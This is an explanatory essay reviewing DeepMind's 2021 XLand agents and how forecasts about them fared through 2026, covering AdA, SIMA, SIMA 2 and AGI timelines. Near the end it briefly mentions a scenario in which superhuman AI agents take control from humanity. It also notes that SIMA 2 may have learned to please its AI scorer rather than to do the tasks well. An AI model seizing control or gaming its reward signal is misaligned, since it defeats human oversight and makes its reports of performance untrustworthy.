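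The argument works against a strict division, and XLand is a good example for it, but it blurs the difference between a general training procedure, like AlphaZero's, and a single trained agent that is itself general, like XLand's. An agent that has to cope with new situations as they arise must itself be general, so XLand was a larger change than one more step along Alexander's scale.

A continuum also doesn't imply any particular rate of progress. Alexander thought the path to AGI was "pretty straight", partly because human brains look like much larger versions of rat brains, and partly because OpenAI and DeepMind kept succeeding by applying the same sort of learning system to new problems. Yet when a reader asked for a number, Alexander leaned towards 50-50, in a passage that compared AI with other technologies people might invent by 2100. Alexander also listed what humans still did better: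 getting training data from the world, learning from few examples, and managing motivation and attention. Alexander thought the last of these was the most likely to need a real breakthrough.

### The case against rapid progress

Learning from few examples was also a central worry for a commenter who had worked on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for measuring whether agents can respect safety constraints while they learn. The commenter doubted that realistic simulators were affordable, and argued that deep reinforcement learning needs huge amounts of data because the agent has to work out everything about its world from scratch and has little reason to learn about anything that doesn't affect its reward.

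Over five generations of XLand training, each place in the population accounted for about 1,650 years of continuous play, and 32 of these places together accounted for more than 50,000 years. A simulator can supply that much play with enough computing, but nobody can get that much experience of a task that can't be simulated well. Extra orders of magnitude of compute do not help much without suitable tasks to train on, and this is the most serious problem for Kokotajlo's forecast as it applies to useful agents.

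The commenter thought the problem could be fixed, but not by scaling XLand as it stood. In the commenter's view, agents would need to start with good knowledge of the world, most likely from a model already trained on other data. For example, a pretrained language model inside the agent could let people state goals in ordinary English. Kokotajlo thought researchers already knew how to build a similar combination, of GPT-3 and game-playing agents. The two disagreed about the prospects of XLand's method, but both thought language models could supply what it lacked.

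Planning was the other obstacle. A reader of Shah's newsletter reported that many researchers expected long-term planning to be the last major ability to arrive. The reader thought GPT-3's progress in language supported this view, and XLand made them only slightly more inclined to think planning might be easier. That small change seems about right, because XLand's short episodes and simple goals require little long-term planning. The reader suggested preparing for AI that matched humans at language and image recognition but remained well below them at planning.

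### How far the result should have moved anyone

When asked for a number in the comments on the XLand post, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. GPT-3 already met Kokotajlo's weak definition of AGI, so Kokotajlo must have meant something much stronger.

The number did not come from XLand. Kokotajlo later recalled getting a median of about 2030 by changing the inputs to a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose own inputs had given a date around 2050. Cotra's model estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution:

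compute needed in year t = compute needed with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in methods by year t.

The forecast date in Cotra's model is when somebody can afford the computation needed for training. Her central estimates for 2020 methods ran from 10^28 operations, based on what a human brain does while growing up, to 10^41, based on the whole of evolution. XLand could affect the forecast by making the lower estimates more plausible, but training its agents took some five orders of magnitude less computation than the lowest of them. A critic objected that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people must be choosing the inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed those intuitions, but admitted it was hard to be sure.

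Kokotajlo had also published *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, on what people could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. One system he imagined, OmegaStar, is a gigantic successor to AlphaStar. Someone who already took that idea seriously had good reason to expect a result like XLand's.

An expected result should not change a forecast much, and probability theory sets a limit. The new probability of a hypothesis is the old one multiplied by

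P(result if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(result overall).

Suppose Kokotajlo had given XLand's result an 80% chance in advance. Even if the result was certain in a world with AGI by 2030, seeing it would multiply the probability of AGI by 2030 by at most 1.25, raising a 50% chance to 62.5%. If the result was 90% likely in a world with AGI by 2030 and 70% likely otherwise, the 50% would rise to about 56%. Kokotajlo could reasonably find the result frightening as confirmation without treating it as much of a reason for shorter timelines.

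By contrast, someone who had not expected the result might have given AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, and thought such a result 60% likely if AGI was coming by then and 20% likely if not. That person should move to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can read the same paper correctly and change their minds by very different amounts. Someone who had expected agents to transfer to realistic environments by 2021 could even have lengthened their timelines. 1a3orn had planned a section on timelines but dropped it because "whether this paper influences your timelines, and in what direction" depended on too many prior beliefs to cover in the explanation.

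## How the 2021 predictions fared, 2022 to 2026

Eighteen months after the XLand paper, DeepMind published something close to the experiment that Kokotajlo's forecast called for. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) described an agent called AdA ("Adaptive Agent"). Its network was about a hundred times larger than the 2021 agents', and it played in an enlarged version of XLand.

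### AdA

XLand 2.0 kept the worlds, goals and co-players that Stooke and colleagues had designed, and added "production rules". When a rule's condition is met, the objects in it vanish and the objects listed in the rule appear. For example, putting a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The rules change from task to task, and the player may not know them. An agent that needs a purple cube when there isn't one has to find out which objects make it, and a wrong combination can use up an object it needs.

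AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. Its network stays fixed during a test, so it can improve only by remembering what happened. Unlike the 2021 agents, it also receives its latest reward as an input.

AdA's network is built around a Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. The single-player version has 353 million parameters and the two-player version 533 million, while the 2021 network had about 3.5 million. The single-player version trained for 100 billion timesteps, half as many as the final 2021 agents, on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. As in 2021, software chose the practice tasks. The most successful method kept an archive of the tasks where AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and returned to them as long as the gap stayed large.

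Extra trials raised AdA's score on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. AdA and human players also attempted 30 hand-designed tasks and improved at about the same rate. The humans reported lag, so the rate of improvement is a safer comparison than the scores. AdA solved some tasks that the humans could not, probably because those tasks required difficult control. The humans solved a few that AdA could not, including Spacer Tool, in which the player must use one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

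AdA worked out hidden rules within minutes, which partly answers the 2021 complaint that XLand's physics never changed. But it often needed several trials, every rule had the same form, and gravity and movement stayed the same. Rohin Shah's 2021 argument from diversity would predict the Spacer Tool failure, since training had hardly ever varied the relevant feature. Bauer and colleagues also showed AdA human demonstrations, which helped a great deal on some tasks but could not make up for what the training tasks lacked.

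The AdA paper also reported how scores changed with model size, which the 2021 paper had left out. Scores rose steadily as the Transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and they rose faster when AdA had more trials. The largest model was about 44 times the size of the smallest, though Bauer and colleagues describe the range as two to three orders of magnitude. By comparison, GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1.

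A larger network alone was not enough, either. When the researchers trained a 265-million-parameter Transformer from scratch, it did much worse than one with 23 million. It outperformed the smaller network only when it spent its first 4 billion timesteps partly imitating a smaller teacher. A larger pool of tasks also helped, especially for larger networks, and increasing network size helped less in simple worlds. So Kokotajlo was right that performance inside XLand would keep improving with scale, but researchers had to keep supplying richer tasks.

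AdA is the best candidate for the first of Kokotajlo's "two more papers". It could learn a new task from a little experience without further training, the ability that had made GPT-3 remarkable, but only within XLand. The second paper would have had to extend that ability to a much wider range of tasks, but DeepMind's next large projects on agents in 3D worlds used a different method.

### The turn to language models

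DeepMind had already tried another way of making a general agent. Its Gato (2022) was a single network that learned from stored examples to play games, caption images, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm. A commenter on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Gato generally did no better than specialised systems, and thought that training on many tasks had sped up the learning of new ones only slightly.

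Skills carried over better in SIMA, an agent trained on commercial video games and research environments (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*). SIMA receives the screen image and an instruction in ordinary English, such as "go to the spaceship", and operates a keyboard and mouse. It learned by imitating human players, without reinforcement learning, and some of its visual components had already been trained on internet data.

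SIMA was mostly limited to instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. On a set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, while experienced players managed 60%. But on average it did 67% better than agents trained on a single environment. The researchers also trained versions on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out. In Goat Simulator 3, the version that hadn't trained on the game did about as well as an agent trained only on it. DeepMind had little data for the game, so the specialized agent was a weak baseline, but general skills such as navigation clearly transferred.

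Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025), in *SIMA 2*, went further and made a language model the agent. They trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini, to produce keyboard and mouse commands. Most of the gameplay data came from people. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check the result.

| | XLand agents (2021) | AdA (2023) | SIMA (2024) | SIMA 2 (2025) |
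|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Coded predicates | Coded predicates | English | Ordinary language, images and sketches |
| Source of skill | Own play | Own play | Human play | Human play, then own play |
| Pretrained parts | None | None | Vision models | A whole Gemini model |
| Main test of generality | New XLand tasks | New XLand tasks and rules | An environment left out of training | Games left out of training |

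In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and nearly as often as experienced players. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay training had used only English.

The researchers tested SIMA 2 on two games kept out of its training, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA. It beat SIMA by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA. ASKA is the cleaner test, because Gemini could draw on the large amount of material about Minecraft on the internet.

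People who had never played these games succeeded on 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. Bolton and colleagues suggest that SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but the samples contained only 16 and 25 tasks. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly. The comparison also covers only people's first attempts, and they learned a game's mechanics within two or three tasks. AdA specialised in such quick learning, while SIMA 2's short memory is one of its acknowledged weaknesses.

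Pretraining alone did not produce these skills. On the games used for training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks before its gameplay training, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. The gameplay training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by 15% on a mathematics test and almost 20% on a science test.

One of the SIMA 2 experiments came closer to XLand's method. In the game ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks that looked achievable, another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. At first it passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After repeated rounds it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players. Since Gemini supplied both the training scores and the final ones, SIMA 2 may partly have learned what Gemini scores highly rather than how to do the tasks better. But there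 is some independent evidence of progress. When people directed an agent trained this way through the game, it built a shelter within an hour, which was further than the original SIMA 2 got. XLand needed a purpose-built world and a fixed list of predicates to generate and score its tasks, whereas Gemini did both in a game that DeepMind had not designed.

### How the agents in wide use came about

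Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is a year-by-year story about AI, published in August 2021, soon after the XLand discussion. Early on, people dream of assistants that can take an instruction such as "Buy me a USB stick", compare the options online and make the purchase. By 2025, developers are less interested in making models bigger than in running them for longer in "bureaucracies", where several models call on one another and check one another's work. In 2026, the age of the AI assistant begins.

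For *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about the story. Kokotajlo thought he had been right that capable agents would arrive in 2025, but wrong about how developers would make them. He had expected developers to literally combine language models with the game-playing agents of the 2010s, by training language models to play lots of games. Developers instead built training environments out of mathematics, coding and web research problems.

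In this method, developers first train a network to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge, and then teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model works through many problems. For each one, it writes out its reasoning, may run a search or some code, and submits an answer. A program checks the answer, for example by running tests on the code, and rewards the model if the answer is correct.

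Some language-model agents, like the XLand agents, are trained with reinforcement learning on a large and varied collection of tasks, with rewards that need no human judge. But the XLand agents started with no knowledge, saw only a 3D world, and learned partly by playing against earlier agents, while language-model agents get most of their breadth from text. The similarities do not show that XLand influenced language-model agents, since reinforcement learning with automatic rewards is much older than XLand.

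The resulting agents can use a computer, browse the internet and work for long periods on their own. Kokotajlo told Collier that 2026 was the year of the AI assistant, as he had predicted in his story.

### Scoring the claims

| Claim made in 2021 | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: two more papers and more compute will bring the GPT-3 of goal-directed agents | AdA improved with scale inside XLand, but broadly capable agents came from language models | Right about the destination, wrong about the route |
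| Kokotajlo: larger agents with more training would cope with first-order logic goals | AdA was far larger, but its goals still used predicates without "every" or "some" | Untested |
| A commenter: XLand agents will adapt to other simulated worlds with fine-tuning | Nobody appears to have tried | Untested |
| Shah: the agents will not generalise to goals outside the predicate language | Their network cannot take in such goals | True by design |
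| Shah: the agents will not work outside XLand, except somewhere very similar | Nobody appears to have tried | Untested |
| A commenter with simulator experience: realistic simulated worlds will cost too much | Developers of the main agents mostly used other kinds of task | Largely right |
| The same commenter: agents will need models pretrained on other data | SIMA 2 and the agents in wide use all start from such models | Right |
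| A newsletter reader, reporting a common view: planning will be the last major obstacle | Language-model agents can work for long periods, but SIMA 2 struggles with very long tasks | Unsettled |

The claims about transfer remain untested, but SIMA's success in environments left out of its training is some indirect evidence that skills learned in one simulated world can help in another, as the commenter expected. However, SIMA had trained in several very different worlds, while the XLand agents had trained in only one. SIMA agents trained without the research environment WorldLab also did especially well in it, partly because it shared a game engine with others they had trained in. That fits Shah's exception for very similar environments. Putting the 2021 agents or AdA into a different simulator would have been a much better test.

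The computing needed for simulation turned out to depend on the kind of world. A reader of 1a3orn's *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* was surprised that XLand ran on Unity, a commercial game engine, but guessed that this added little to the total computing because the scenes were simple and the agent itself needed far more. Abi Raad and colleagues, who used richer commercial games, needed a graphics processor for every running copy, so they couldn't run the hundreds or thousands of copies common in reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had also overlooked the cost of having a language model process a game's images, and how little a company would earn from a chatbot that plays Minecraft.

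Generated worlds may yet weaken the objection. Bolton and colleagues trained SIMA 2 in city scenes produced by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that creates an interactive world from a description. SIMA 2 then improved on most test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. These were mainly navigation tasks, so the improvement is little evidence of whether generated worlds are accurate enough to teach an agent to handle objects.

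Agents that can work for long periods are a real advance on XLand's two-minute episodes, but an agent can work for a long time without a good plan. SIMA 2 still struggles with very long tasks, precise control and understanding complex 3D scenes. Planning is therefore one of several remaining obstacles in 3D worlds, and there is no clear sign that it will be the last.

### Pace and present timelines

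Kokotajlo predicted the pace of AI progress much better than the route it took. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander wrote that the 2021 story got almost everything right, but he listed some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025, and the expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Kokotajlo is less sure about propaganda, because the people who run such campaigns don't publish their results. He also admits that he overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. His forecast of hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 was too low.

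XLand contributed little to this record. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had extrapolated the growth of language models and asked himself what the obvious next step would be at each stage. The story relied most on game-playing agents in its description of the training method, which he now calls "totally wrong".

Kokotajlo thinks fewer people overestimated the speed of AI progress than underestimated it. He told Collier that the "sensible moderates" had repeatedly been wrong about AI over the past decade. Some people had been too bullish, he said, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had expected AGI by now. But he considered them a small minority compared with those who had long dismissed AGI as science fiction. This is his impression rather than a count of predictions, and it favours people who think as he does.

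Kokotajlo said many of those doubters now accept that AGI might arrive in the 2030s, which makes his own 50% chance of AGI by 2030 look less extreme than it did in 2021. He later recalled that his median was about 2029 when he wrote the 2021 story, and said his timelines had shortened somewhat since. His next scenario, AI 2027, ends with superhuman agents able to take control from humanity, although when discussing it he guessed that 2028 was more likely than 2027. He also said that Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and co-author of both SIMA papers, was already forecasting in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.
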